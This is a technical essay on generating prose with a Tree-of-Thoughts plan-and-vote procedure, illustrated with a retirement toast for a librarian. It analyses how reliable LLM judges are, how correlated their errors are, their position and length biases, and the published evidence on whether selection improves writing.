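The more detail a plan specifies, the more alike its drafts will be. A plan like "Build the toast around an overdue book" is too short for a judge to tell whether the speech will work. A sentence-by-sentence outline shows the judge almost everything, but five drafts written from it will be close copies, leaving the judge little to choose between in the second vote. In the formula, extra detail raises ρ among the drafts. Even in Hugging Face's example run, where the plans were short, most of the drafts reused their wording.

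A good plan specifies the choices that the judge should compare and leaves the exact wording undecided. For the toast, those choices are the central idea, the order of the anecdotes and the ending, and 50 to 80 words are enough to describe them.

### Keeping plans that score badly at first

A plan can look weaker than the text it would produce. The librarian plan built from things pupils said might seem thin in outline and still make the best speech. Madahar (2025), in *Lateral Tree-of-Thoughts Surpasses ToT by Incorporating Logically-Consistent, Low-Utility Candidates*, proposes a search that gives such candidates a second chance. Madahar argues that ordinary Tree-of-Thoughts wastes a large budget in two ways: extra samples turn into near-duplicates, and early scores penalize ideas that pay off late. The early score of a candidate is modeled as

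v = μ − λΔ + ε

where μ is now that candidate's eventual value, Δ is the number of steps until it pays off, λ is the penalty per step and ε is noise.

The method develops high-scoring candidates as usual in a main pool and puts low-scoring but logically consistent ones into a second pool. It extends each candidate in the second pool by a short step, keeps those that improved most, extends them further, and repeats. Starting with 64 candidates and keeping a quarter after each round, it extends 64 by one step, 16 by four steps and 4 by sixteen steps, for a total of 192 steps. A candidate joins the main pool as soon as it meets that pool's standard and passes a repeat check.

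Madahar did not test the method on prose. The benchmarks are mathematics, programming and the Game of 24, and even for these, the result tables contain forecasts that Madahar intended to replace with measurements. No experiment therefore supports the word "surpasses" in the title.

The idea is also awkward to apply to writing. Logical consistency is a useful filter in algebra, but it rules out almost no dull plans for a toast. A simple adaptation would be to keep the two best plans, write only an opening paragraph from each, and vote again before writing full drafts. Two 100-word openings take only about 260 tokens, although there is no evidence yet that this step improves the result.

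### Checking whether the candidates differ

The quickest check is to read the plans side by side. Suppose the model proposes these three:

- Her career as a book, with a chapter for each decade
- Thirty years in the library, told as a story with a beginning, a middle and an end
- The pages of her working life, turned one at a time

These are three versions of one plan, and the judge's preference among them hardly matters.

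A near tie is a weaker sign that the candidates are too similar, since two very different plans can also be equally good. Results over many requests are more informative. If the winner gets at least three of the five ballots in only about 30 of 100 votes, as would happen with random voting, the judge is probably guessing, either because the candidates are alike or because it cannot tell them apart. Clear majorities do not prove that the candidates differ, because a judge that favors whichever plan is listed first can vote unanimously on five identical plans.

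Counting distinct ideas is a more useful measure. A person or a model labels each plan's central idea, and the program computes the effective number of ideas, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of plans with idea i. Schaeffer and colleagues used this measure. Five plans score 5 if their ideas all differ and 1 if they all share the same idea. The librarian's original five plans, two of which were versions of the same joke, score 3.8. If four plans share an idea and one differs, the score is 1.6.

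Automatic measures are best for comparing prompts on the same requests. Embedding similarity has no reliable cutoff, since different ideas can score above 0.8. Matthews and Hamilton used Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of distinct content words two texts share by the number that appear in either. It needs no model but misses paraphrases.

None of these measures shows how much better the best candidate is than the average one. The program can estimate this by having an independent evaluator score all five drafts for a few dozen requests, then computing the spread within each set. Part of that spread is scoring noise. When GPT-4 scored the same passage repeatedly in the 2023 experiments, its scores had a standard deviation of about 0.56 on a ten-point scale. If single scores within a set have a standard deviation of 0.65, the real spread is only √(0.65² − 0.56²), or 0.33. Even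 a perfect judge would then gain about 0.4 points by choosing the best of five.

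## Voting, and the errors that judges make

With a perfect judge, choosing the best of five independent drafts would improve quality by about 1.2 standard deviations. The gain is smaller with real judges because they sometimes pick a worse draft. Extra votes can correct mistakes that vary from one vote to the next, but not those the judge makes every time.

### Four ways to compare five candidates

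The original procedure uses a list vote, which puts all five candidates in one prompt. In other formats, the judge sees one or two candidates at a time. Any of these formats can include a rubric, a written list of criteria.

| Format | Calls for five candidates | Where it suits prose |
|---|---|---|
| List vote | 1 per ballot, so 5 for five ballots | Plans and short drafts |
| Separate scores | 5 | Removing drafts below a minimum standard, or texts too long to compare side by side |
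| Pairwise comparison | 10, or 20 with both orders | A final choice between two or three close drafts |
| Scores on a four-part rubric | 5, or 20 with one call per criterion | Letters, product descriptions and other texts with stated requirements |

Scoring drafts separately often fails to distinguish good drafts from each other. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had Llama 3.3 rate 100 stories by five other models on a scale from 1 to 5. It gave every story a 5 for creativity, originality, fluency and literary value. A program choosing among five such drafts by score would have to pick at random.

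Pairwise comparison forces a choice, but the number of calls grows quickly with the number of drafts. Comparing every pair of five 430-token drafts in both orders takes 20 calls and 17,200 tokens of draft text, compared with 2,150 for one list ballot. The results can also be circular, with draft 1 beating draft 2, draft 2 beating draft 3, and draft 3 beating draft 1. A knockout needs only four comparisons, or eight with both orders, but one wrong result can eliminate the best draft.

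With a rubric, someone has to decide how the separate scores add up. In *HoWToBench*, a set of 1,302 Chinese writing tasks, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a judge that invents its own criteria and total in a single reply with a method that fixes a weight for each criterion and leaves the addition to a program:

total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here sᵢ is the score on criterion i, and the weights add up to 1. When the researchers repeated the evaluations, each criterion's share of the total changed more than three times as much when the judge calculated the total itself as when they used the weighted formula. They also rewrote 50 texts as poems, regardless of what the task had asked for. The judge using its own criteria raised its scores by an average of 0.8 points out of 10, while the weighted totals fell by 0.6.

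A rubric seems to make little difference for creative writing. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 526 pairs of creative texts for which people had chosen a winner. A rubric raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 52.7% to 57.2%, but Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM judges did no better with one.

### What repeated ballots buy

Suppose the judge compares two drafts, each ballot is right with probability p, and the ballots are independent. The probability that at least three of five ballots are right is

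P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If p is 60%, the majority is right 68% of the time. If p is 70%, it is right 84% of the time. But if p is 40%, the majority is right only 32% of the time, which is worse than a single ballot.

A vote on five candidates works in a similar way, except that a plan can win without a majority. If each ballot has a 40% chance of naming the best plan and a 15% chance of naming each of the others, five ballots raise the best plan's chance of winning from 40% to 55%, with ties broken at random. If a different plan has the 40% chance and the best plan has only 15%, five ballots lower the best plan's chance of winning from 15% to 11%. Repeated voting favors the plan that the judge is most likely to name, even when another plan is better.

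### Why ballots from one model share their errors

The calculation assumes independent errors, but five votes from one model reading the same prompt can share errors. Suppose the judge overrates long drafts by one point and its scores also vary randomly by about one point. Averaging five scores shrinks the random variation to about 0.45 points but leaves the bias toward length at one point.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how strongly a judge's errors correlate across repeated votes. They sampled each judge repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7 on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead judges. The correlation, ρ, was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models.

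Their statistical model gives each pair of answers its own probability q that a ballot will be right. Across pairs, q follows a beta distribution:

q ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s), with s = 1/ρ − 1

When ρ is close to 1, most values of q are close to 0 or 1. The judge is then almost always right about some pairs and almost always wrong about others, so more ballots rarely change the result. This model predicted the accuracy of repeated votes to within two percentage points, while the assumption of independence was typically off by eight or nine. The table applies the model to a vote between two drafts.

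| One ballot is right | Majority of five, independent | Majority of five, ρ = 0.2 | Majority of five, ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 64% | 60% |
| 70% | 84% | 76% | 71% |

At ρ = 0.7, which is typical of the MiniMax judges, four extra votes add at most one percentage point. When Feng and colleagues repeated rubric scoring ten times, the cost rose from $1.31 to $13.17, but the correlation with human ratings stayed at 0.89.

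Repeating the same ballot five times is therefore a poor use of compute. Extra ballots are more useful if something changes between them, such as the order of the candidates or the judging model.

### Panels of different models

Different models also make many of the same mistakes. A standard way to express this is the effective number of votes,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is now the average correlation between the errors of two judges. For Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared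 with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for nine independent judges. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Stronger models can share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers in which one answer was known to be better. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together gave as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models.

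Errors were much less correlated between leading models and small open-weight models, at 0.07. A mixed panel of eleven judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent ones. However, its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone, because the smaller judges were less accurate. On a second dataset, where the strong models did much worse, the mixed panel was more accurate than they were, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

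Adding a new model to a panel of judges usually helps more than adding a new prompt. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels product data for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The panel still outperformed every individual judge.

High confidence does little to rule out errors that judges share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at the 84 cases in which a cheaper kind of judging model was most confidently wrong. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% expected from their usual answer patterns.

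Most of these tasks have a correct answer, so judges may share more or fewer errors when they assess prose. For the toast, two or three capable models from different families are probably enough, with a person choosing when they disagree.

### Position, length and machine style

The order of the answers can change a judge's verdict. When Yang and colleagues swapped two answers, the smallest Qwen3 judge changed its verdict 32% of the time, and the newest MiniMax model did so 14.7% of the time. Drafts written from the same plan are often closer in quality than those answers, so order may affect votes on drafts more.

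Shuffling the candidates evens out this bias on average, but with five ballots the program can do better by rotating the list:

- Ballot 1: plans 1, 2, 3, 4, 5
- Ballot 2: plans 2, 3, 4, 5, 1
- Ballot 3: plans 3, 4, 5, 1, 2
- Ballot 4: plans 4, 5, 1, 2, 3
- Ballot 5: plans 5, 1, 2, 3, 4

Every plan now appears once in every position. If the judge always chooses the first plan it reads, the result is a five-way tie instead of a false unanimous vote. In a pairwise vote, the program can have the judge compare the two drafts in both orders and count a win only if the same draft wins twice.

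Judges often favor longer texts. Yang and colleagues padded answers with a fixed string of harmless, generic text. On their measure of length bias, the smallest judge scored 0.55 and the MiniMax models about 0.13. People may share this preference to some extent. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) collected pairs of stories from a Reddit writing forum, and the longer story had more upvotes in 65% of them. A judge trained on pairs like these, without a correction for length, chose the longer story most of the time.

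Longer texts can also score lower, as they did by a small margin in *HoWToBench* on tasks that started from an outline or a topic. A length limit handles both cases. A two-minute toast is about 260 words, so the draft prompt can ask for 240 to 280, and the program can remove drafts outside that range before the vote. Plans need a limit too, since a longer plan can look better thought out.

**Machine style.** Tutone and colleagues also gave their judge 100 stories written by people, without revealing who wrote which stories. Human readers rated the two groups about equally for creativity, averaging 3.16 for the human stories and 3.27 for the machine ones. The judge rated the machine stories higher on all eleven qualities in the study. For authenticity (a genuine and personal voice), it gave the machine stories 4.97 and the human stories 4.42.

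The researchers call this self-preference, but Llama had not written any of the stories. A general preference for machine prose would fit the results better. Using a different model as the judge is still sensible because it removes any preference for the writer's own habits, but the new judge may also favor polished, predictable prose. If one model writes all five drafts, the most typical draft will probably get too many votes. A person can check for this more reliably than a model can.

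### How often judges agree with readers

Fein and colleagues tested judges on 2,480 pairs of human-written stories, balanced for length, using Reddit votes as the measure of quality. The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes 73% of the time, and small open models scored 56% to 60%. Judges trained on 43,827 other pairs reached 78%.

Their follow-up experiment is closer to the two-stage procedure. They generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and one of the trained judges picked the best and the worst for each prompt. In a study with 46 readers, people preferred the story picked as best 57% of the time and the one picked as worst 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on the same pairs. These results are discouraging because choosing between the best and worst of 64 stories should be easier than choosing among five drafts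 from one plan.

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on pairs of competent texts, after texts with obvious errors had been removed. Eleven trained annotators helped build the test set, WritingPreferenceBench, which has 1,800 pairs in English and Chinese. At least two of three annotators had to agree on the better text in each pair. Fourteen prompted judges picked that text 53.9% of the time on average, barely above chance. The best reached 68.7% in English. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80% on English poems and 35% on scripts, but the samples for those two genres were small, so luck may explain part of the gap.

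Newer models have not done much better on this test. On the subset that Chen and colleagues used, judges including GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.1 scored between 51% and 64% without a rubric. None of these writing studies tested judges newer than the GPT-5 generation, so current models may agree with readers more often.

Studies that use scores instead of pairs also find weak agreement. Tutone and colleagues collected 441 ratings from 115 people for their 200 stories. They compared the judge's rankings with the readers' using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For the human-written stories, τ was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. With only about two ratings per story, the human averages are noisy, so even a perfect judge would not have come close to 1.

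*HoWToBench* reports a much higher figure, a correlation of 0.93, but it compares the average scores of nine models. Thirty-six annotators rated the models' texts on 221 tasks, and averaging over 221 texts cancels most errors on individual texts. A judge can therefore rank models correctly and still be poor at choosing one draft out of five.

Giving the judge an intermediate step may help. In *Decoupled Analysis-Judging*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 200 six-part answers to problems set in the future, such as plastic waste in the oceans. One model extracted evidence on each criterion, and a second model scored that evidence without seeing the answer. Agreement with human raters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.24 for direct scoring to 0.64. Agreement between two human raters was 0.84.

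Some of that gain comes from correcting scores that were too generous, a correction that would not matter when choosing among drafts. But the ordinary correlation, which is unaffected by a constant excess, also rose from 0.33 to 0.69. Having one model do the analysis and the scoring in the same reply, roughly as the standard vote prompt does, gave only 0.21. Wang and colleagues also tried a Tree-of-Thoughts judge, which generated three scores at each step and chose one. It reached 0.22 and used about 20 times as many tokens as direct scoring.

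For a toast, the extraction prompt could list each draft's central idea, its most specific details, its ending and any requirement it misses. In a second prompt, the final judge would then choose a draft using only the lists. The method also raised agreement on a set of short stories, from 0.36 to 0.71. However, the final judge never reads the prose, so it cannot notice a clumsy sentence unless the problem is included in the list.

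We can estimate the expected gain in quality from a judge's accuracy on pairs. If quality and the judge's ratings are both normally distributed with a correlation of r, the judge orders a random pair correctly with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. Choosing the draft it rates highest out of five independent drafts then raises quality by an average of 1.16r standard deviations.

| Pairs in the right order | Correlation r | Gain from the best of five, in standard deviations |
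|---|---|---|
| 54% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| 73% | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.16 |

A judge with 54% accuracy, the average on WritingPreferenceBench, captures about an eighth of the possible gain, while one with 73% accuracy, the best result on LitBench, captures two-thirds. Both accuracies are probably too high for drafts written from the same plan, because the benchmarks left out pairs that people had rated about equally.

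### Judging a plan before the text exists

A judge voting on plans has to estimate how good each text will be before it exists, and some of what makes a text good is not in the plan. For example, a toast planned around "a running joke about silence" could be the best or the worst, depending on the jokes.

In the Game of 24, the judge could add 5, 5 and 14 to confirm that the branch reached 24, but there is no comparable way to check a writing plan. Yao and colleagues reasonably argued that a judge's estimates only need to be approximately helpful, but they did not report whether the winning plans led to better passages than the losing plans would have.

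If the plan accounts for half of the variance in draft quality and the writing accounts for the rest, a perfect judge of plans would raise draft quality by 1.16 × √0.5, or 0.82 standard deviations, by choosing the best of five. A judge that orders 60% of pairs of plans correctly would raise it by only 0.25 standard deviations.

The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, whose task ended with a detailed plan of action. On the six criteria for the plan, direct scoring agreed with human raters at only 0.07 to 0.17, while the two-step method reached 0.44 to 0.54. These were plans for solving a problem rather than outlines for a text, and the raters scored the plans themselves. Predicting the quality of a text before it is written is presumably harder.

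Judges may also favor the wrong kind of plan. In the story ratings by Tutone and colleagues, the judge's creativity scores tracked elaboration most closely and did not correlate with its scores for surprise, while human readers' creativity ratings were strongly linked to surprise. A judge that scored plans the same way would choose a detailed, conventional plan over a brief, unusual one.

The vote prompt for plans should therefore cover only what the judge can assess from a plan. For the toast, the judge could check whether there is one central idea, whether the anecdotes lead to the ending, whether the plan could apply to any other librarian, and whether it fits into two minutes. Questions about wit, rhythm or emotional effect are better left for the vote on the drafts. If the vote on the plans is split, the program can write two or three drafts from each of the top two, which takes about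 as much computation as writing five from one.

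## How much the text improved when it was measured

The main evidence that the two-stage procedure improves prose is still Yao and colleagues' May 2023 experiment. Passages written with the procedure scored about 0.6 points higher for coherence, on a 10-point scale, than passages planned and written in a single reply. Later studies have mostly tested one part of the procedure, usually choosing among finished texts.

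### The 2023 experiment

Yao and colleagues made 100 inputs, each containing four sentences from an online random-sentence generator. For each input, GPT-4 had to write a passage of four paragraphs, each ending with one of the sentences. It wrote passages using direct prompting, chain-of-thought prompting (a plan and a passage in one reply), and the two-stage procedure.

GPT-4 also rated each passage for coherence five times, on a scale of 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the ratings. They repeated the comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also tried revision, in which GPT-4 reread its last passage and rewrote it unless it judged the passage already "perfectly coherent", up to five times.

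| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 6.19 | 4.47 |
| Chain-of-thought | 6.93 | 5.16 |
| Two-stage procedure | 7.56 | 6.62 |
| Direct prompting, then revision | 7.67 | not tested |
| Two-stage procedure, then revision | 7.91 | not tested |

With GPT-4, the two-stage procedure scored 1.37 points higher than direct prompting. More than half of that gain, 0.74 points, came from asking for a plan first, which raised the cost of a passage from 6 cents to 7. The extra candidates and votes added the other 0.63 points and raised the cost to 32 cents.

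GPT-3.5 gained more than GPT-4 from generating candidates and voting on them, scoring 1.46 points higher than with chain-of-thought. Its two-stage passages scored higher than GPT-4's direct ones and almost as high as GPT-4's chain-of-thought passages. Perhaps a weaker model's drafts vary more in coherence, so choosing among them helps more. GPT-4 also had less room to improve on a ten-point scale. Two models are too few to distinguish between these explanations, but the results give some reason to expect stronger models to gain less.

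Random variation in the ratings adds only about 0.025 points of uncertainty to these averages, given a standard deviation of 0.56 per rating and 500 ratings per method. Differences between passages matter more. If scores varied by about one point from passage to passage, the difference between two methods would have a standard error of about 0.14. The 0.63-point gain would then be much too large to be chance, but revision's lead of 0.11 over the two-stage procedure could easily be chance. Still, revision brought an ordinary direct passage up to the level of the two-stage winner without any voting.

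Yao and colleagues also adapted the procedure to question answering, replacing the five plans with five problem-solving strategies. They used 100 questions from each of two tests. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the model answered 51 correctly with direct prompting, 86 with chain-of-thought and 90 with the two-stage procedure. On StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no answers depend on several facts, the corresponding scores were 73, 82 and 83.

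These gains over chain-of-thought are too small to count as evidence of an improvement. Even if the procedure had corrected four wrong arithmetic answers and spoiled none, all four changes would go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. The researchers said the gains were small because GPT-4 already did very well on both tests with chain-of-thought, and because StrategyQA mainly requires knowledge, which voting cannot supply. They recommended the method for tasks that chain-of-thought handles badly, and a short toast from a current model is not obviously one of them.

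### What the human comparison establishes

Some of the researchers also compared a two-stage passage with a chain-of-thought passage for each of the 100 inputs, reading the two in random order without knowing which was which. They judged the two-stage passage more coherent in 41 pairs, the chain-of-thought passage more coherent in 21, and the two similarly coherent in 38.

A sign test leaves out the ties and gives the probability that 62 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 41 to 21:

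p = 2 × [C(62, 41) + C(62, 42) + … + C(62, 62)] / 2⁶² ≈ 0.015

C(62, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the 62 pairs. A split this uneven would occur about 1.5% of the time if the readers had no preference, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The size of the preference is much less certain. Readers chose the two-stage passage in 41 of the 62 pairs where they had a preference (66%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 77%. The result is also fragile, because switching two of those 41 choices would make the split 39 to 23 and raise p to 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

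The test treats the 62 choices as independent. Yao and colleagues did not report how many people took part, and if one person read most of the pairs, that person's taste could have swayed many choices the same way. A low p-value also cannot show that other readers would agree, or which part of the procedure caused the difference.

Counting ties, the human readers did not prefer the two-stage passage in 59 of the 100 pairs, although it cost more than four times as much to produce. They did not judge direct prompting, revision or GPT-3.5, so the only evidence for those results is GPT-4's scores.

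### Weaknesses in the design

GPT-4 wrote the passages, voted on them and scored the winners. If it rates tidy closing paragraphs more highly than people do, its votes would favor passages that have them, and its scores would rise even if readers saw no improvement. This could account for a large part of the gain. If the true scores of the five drafts for an input had a standard deviation of only 0.54, a draft vote that matched those scores perfectly would alone add 0.63 points.

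The human comparison is the only check on this problem, but the readers were evaluating their own method. Hiding the source of each passage prevented them from deliberately favoring it, but they had probably seen many outputs from both methods and might have recognized the difference in style.

**Coherence is only one part of good writing.** Measuring it made sense when the input was four unrelated sentences, since the hard part is connecting them. Coherence may matter less to people choosing between ordinary stories. When Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs of stories from their Reddit data, the more popular story often had a twist or surprising humor, while the less popular one often felt dry. Some of the less popular stories were incoherent or had grammatical errors, but these flaws did not generally explain why they lost. Selecting for coherence could therefore produce a smoother story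 that readers like no better.

The scores also did not measure whether the passages followed the instructions. Yao and colleagues skipped this because GPT-4 usually got the required endings right, but Hugging Face's example run showed that it did not always do so. A judge looking for coherence might even reward a wrong ending, since changing an awkward required sentence is an easy way to make a passage more coherent. Counting the wrong endings for each method would have shown how often each one failed to follow the instructions.

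The simpler methods used less computation and did not select among passages. Yao and colleagues generated ten chain-of-thought passages for every input but never had GPT-4 vote for the best one. Doing so would have needed only some extra votes, and it would have shown whether the tree was better than writing several passages and picking one.

They also changed two things at once. The comparison between chain-of-thought and the two-stage procedure leaves half of this table empty:

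| | One draft | Vote among five drafts |
|---|---|---|
| **One plan** | 6.93 | not measured |
| **Vote among five plans** | not measured | 7.56 |

The vote on plans might have produced most of the gain or none of it. For the puzzles, however, the researchers tested some components separately. In the Game of 24, the models solved 64% of games when GPT-4 proposed the steps and GPT-3.5 evaluated them, and 31% when the roles were swapped. Proposing good steps therefore mattered more than evaluating them. There is no equivalent result for writing, where evaluation is harder and the balance might be different.

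### Has anyone repeated it?

No one appears to have published a repeat of the original comparison with current models. Evidence was already scarce in 2023, when Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed ways to improve a model after training in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to achieve the same result. The gain from chain-of-thought prompting was more than 9 on many benchmarks, but they had too little data to estimate the gain from Tree-of-Thoughts. They also called the tasks used to test Tree-of-Thoughts fairly simple compared with practical uses such as programming.

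The closest thing to a repeat is *Unleashing the Power of Tree-of-Thoughts for Edge-Enabled AIGC Service Provisioning* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), a computer networking study on spreading the procedure's model calls across nearby devices to reduce the wait. It reused the four-sentence task with ten inputs. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote the passages, and GPT-5.4 scored them from 1 to 10. But Qwen wrote each passage in a single step, with no votes, so the experiment did not test whether the procedure helps.

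Liu and colleagues varied the length C from 50 to 200 tokens and fitted a curve to the scores:

score = 10 − 49.13 · e^(−0.046C)

The scores on the curve are about 5.1 at 50 tokens, 9.5 at 100 and almost exactly 10 at 200, which is suspiciously high for a small model. The four required sentences would fill most of a 50-token passage, so the curve may mainly show whether the passage was long enough for the model to finish. It also suggests that the original scoring method is no longer very useful, because if a single passage from a small model gets nearly full marks, the method can't measure an improvement from voting.

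The rest of the study simulates the full procedure. Its quality figures come from curves of this kind, and the total is the sum of the scores for all the plans and passages, including discarded ones. The reported results are about delay and provide no evidence of better writing.

Repeating the 2023 comparison would be cheap. At the token prices assumed earlier, generating two-stage passages for 100 inputs would cost $14 to $22, or roughly $70 with a model that reasons before each reply. Most of the total cost would be paying people to read the results.

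### A tree with retrieval

*RATT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the AAAI conference, includes a later test of Tree-of-Thoughts on a task labeled "creative writing". In RATT, short for Retrieval Augmented Thought Tree, the model writes several candidates at each step, looks up related documents and corrects the candidates against them. It then merges all the candidates into one text, without a vote, and expands that text in the next round.

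The test compared RATT with direct prompting, chain-of-thought, Tree-of-Thoughts and a retrieval method without a tree on three writing tasks, all using GPT-3.5 Turbo. Reviewers, half of them human and half GPT-4, scored the texts out of ten for soundness, relevance, coherence and clarity. RATT scored highest on every criterion. In a separate comparison on GPT-4o, RATT and the other retrieval method both clearly improved on direct prompting.

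That result is weak evidence about the two-stage procedure, partly because it comes from only three tasks. The example in the published prompts, "Introduce Jin-Yong's Life", asks for a biography of a Chinese novelist, which is closer to an encyclopedia entry than to a story. RATT had a large advantage on that kind of request because it could look things up in Wikipedia and ordinary Tree-of-Thoughts could not. RATT's merging prompt also asks for a more detailed and comprehensive answer, which suits a biography better than a two-minute toast.

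The Tree-of-Thoughts baseline is doubtful too. It used code by Kye Gomez, apparently the popular unofficial version that Princeton NLP warns cannot reproduce the 2023 results. On the Game of 24, it solved 14% of randomly selected games with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Yao and colleagues' version solved 19% with the same model family, on games chosen for being relatively hard. RATT may well be a good way to write factual text, but its lead is weak evidence that merging candidates is better than voting on them.

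### Choosing among finished texts

The evidence is better for the second half of the procedure, in which a judge picks one of several complete texts. The strongest study used professional writers as readers. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, collected 100 first drafts of fiction, non-fiction and product marketing from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Versions of the two models trained on experienced writers' edits then produced 20 edited texts from each draft. A separate judge, trained on the same collection of edits, scored them all.

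For each first draft, the researchers discarded any edit that scored lower than the draft. They then showed professional writers the draft, a random edit from those that remained, and the highest-scoring edit. Nine writers took part, and three of them ranked each set.

| Version | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Highest-scoring edit | 1.58 |
| Random edit | 2.09 |
| First draft | 2.26 |

Editing alone improved the average rank by only 0.17, while choosing the best edit improved it by another 0.51. Some of the 0.17 came from the judge having already removed the worst edits. The highest-scoring edit ranked first in all three kinds of writing and with both models. This is good evidence that selection can improve prose by the standards of skilled readers.

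The judge's choice was also more reliable when its scores were further apart. When two versions differed by half a point or less, an individual writer agreed with the judge only 55% of the time. When they differed by more than three points, agreement rose to 80%. Five drafts from the same plan will often have similar scores, so agreement on many of the votes in the two-stage procedure is probably closer to 55% than to 80%.

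A prompted judge probably could not do the same. Chakrabarty and colleagues tested several judges on 4,729 pairs of texts, most of them rated by experts. Their trained judge picked the better text 74% of the time, compared with 64% for OpenAI's o3, 52% for o1 and 41% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored low partly because it tended to pick machine-written text over human writing, which doesn't matter when one model has written every draft. But it also picked the preferred version only 38% of the time in a set comparing machine-written paragraphs with each other and with edited versions.

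The trained judge had an advantage with these readers because it had learned from edits by people trained in creative writing, and the nine writers came from similar university programs. On pairs of chatbot answers rated by the general public, it was right only 51% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4o. A judge that suits professional writers may therefore not help with a toast for a room full of pupils.

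*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar kind of selection on short stories. In its benchmark, a judge sees four stories written for the same premise and must pick the one that people preferred. Random choice would be right 25% of the time. GPT-4o, the best existing judge, was right 66.3% of the time, and a small model that the researchers trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories was right 75.0% of the time.

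These figures look encouraging next to the accuracies on pairs described earlier, but the test was easier in some ways. The four stories usually came from four different models, so they probably differed more than five drafts by one model would. Language models ranked the stories first, and people checked those rankings or, where the models disagreed strongly, ranked the stories themselves. This probably favored judges with a language model's usual tastes.

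Xia and colleagues then used the judges to choose the best of 16 stories for each of about 100 premises. Llama 3.1 wrote the stories, and human annotators ranked all 16. The new judge picked a worse story than an older judge did in fewer than 30% of cases. This only compares the judges with each other. A randomly chosen story would have an average rank of 8.5 out of 16, so reporting the average rank of each judge's choices would have shown how much selection helped.

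Fein and colleagues found a 57% to 41% preference for the best of 64 stories over the worst, which gives a rough idea of the effect on ordinary readers. Most people, however, want to know whether the chosen story is better than the one they would have received anyway. An average story lies about halfway between the best and the worst, so a simple model of preferences predicts that readers would prefer the best story to an average one only about 54% of the time. Choosing from five stories instead of 64 would help even less.

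One of their side results is relevant to ballot design. Trained judges that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict were right 72% of the time, compared with 78% for those that answered immediately. The standard ballot also begins with an analysis, so a ballot containing only the number of the chosen draft would be worth testing, although prompted judges may behave differently from trained ones.

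### Whether better plans lead to better texts

Much less evidence exists for the first vote. None of these studies had people compare texts written from winning and losing plans.

*A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (Song, 2026) compared seven writing systems, four of which make an outline first, on single chapters, sets of chapters and whole books. It scored outlines and texts separately. No system was best at every length, and the systems' rankings by outline quality and by text quality agreed only moderately.

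If that were also true of competing plans for one request, voting on plans would be less useful than it seems. If plan quality and text quality had a correlation of 0.5, even a perfect judge choosing the best of five plans would improve the text by only 0.58 standard deviations. But Song's results cannot support a precise estimate. The text comparison used six samples, the same model wrote and judged everything, and a human check covered only four cases. The systems also outlined existing texts, and the judge scored the outlines mainly on how well they matched the source, which is different from judging how promising a plan is for a new text.

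A further analysis by Chakrabarty and colleagues suggests that a very good plan helps, but only to a limited extent. They gave several models short descriptions, averaging 30 words, of passages by award-winning writers, and then detailed descriptions averaging 180 words. The models' median scores from the trained judge ranged from 4.8 to 6.6 out of 10 with the short descriptions, and the best models reached about 7.0 with the detailed ones. Creative-writing students who worked from the same details scored 8.6.

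The extra details came from excellent published prose, so they were probably better than any plan a model would propose for itself. They were also half to three-quarters as long as the finished passage, far longer than a normal plan. Even so, the models' texts scored well below the students' texts. The judge that scored them was trained partly on work by award-winning authors and creative-writing students, and no readers checked this comparison. But the scores suggest that even if a current model chose the right plan for the librarian's toast, much of the toast's quality would still depend on how well the model wrote it.

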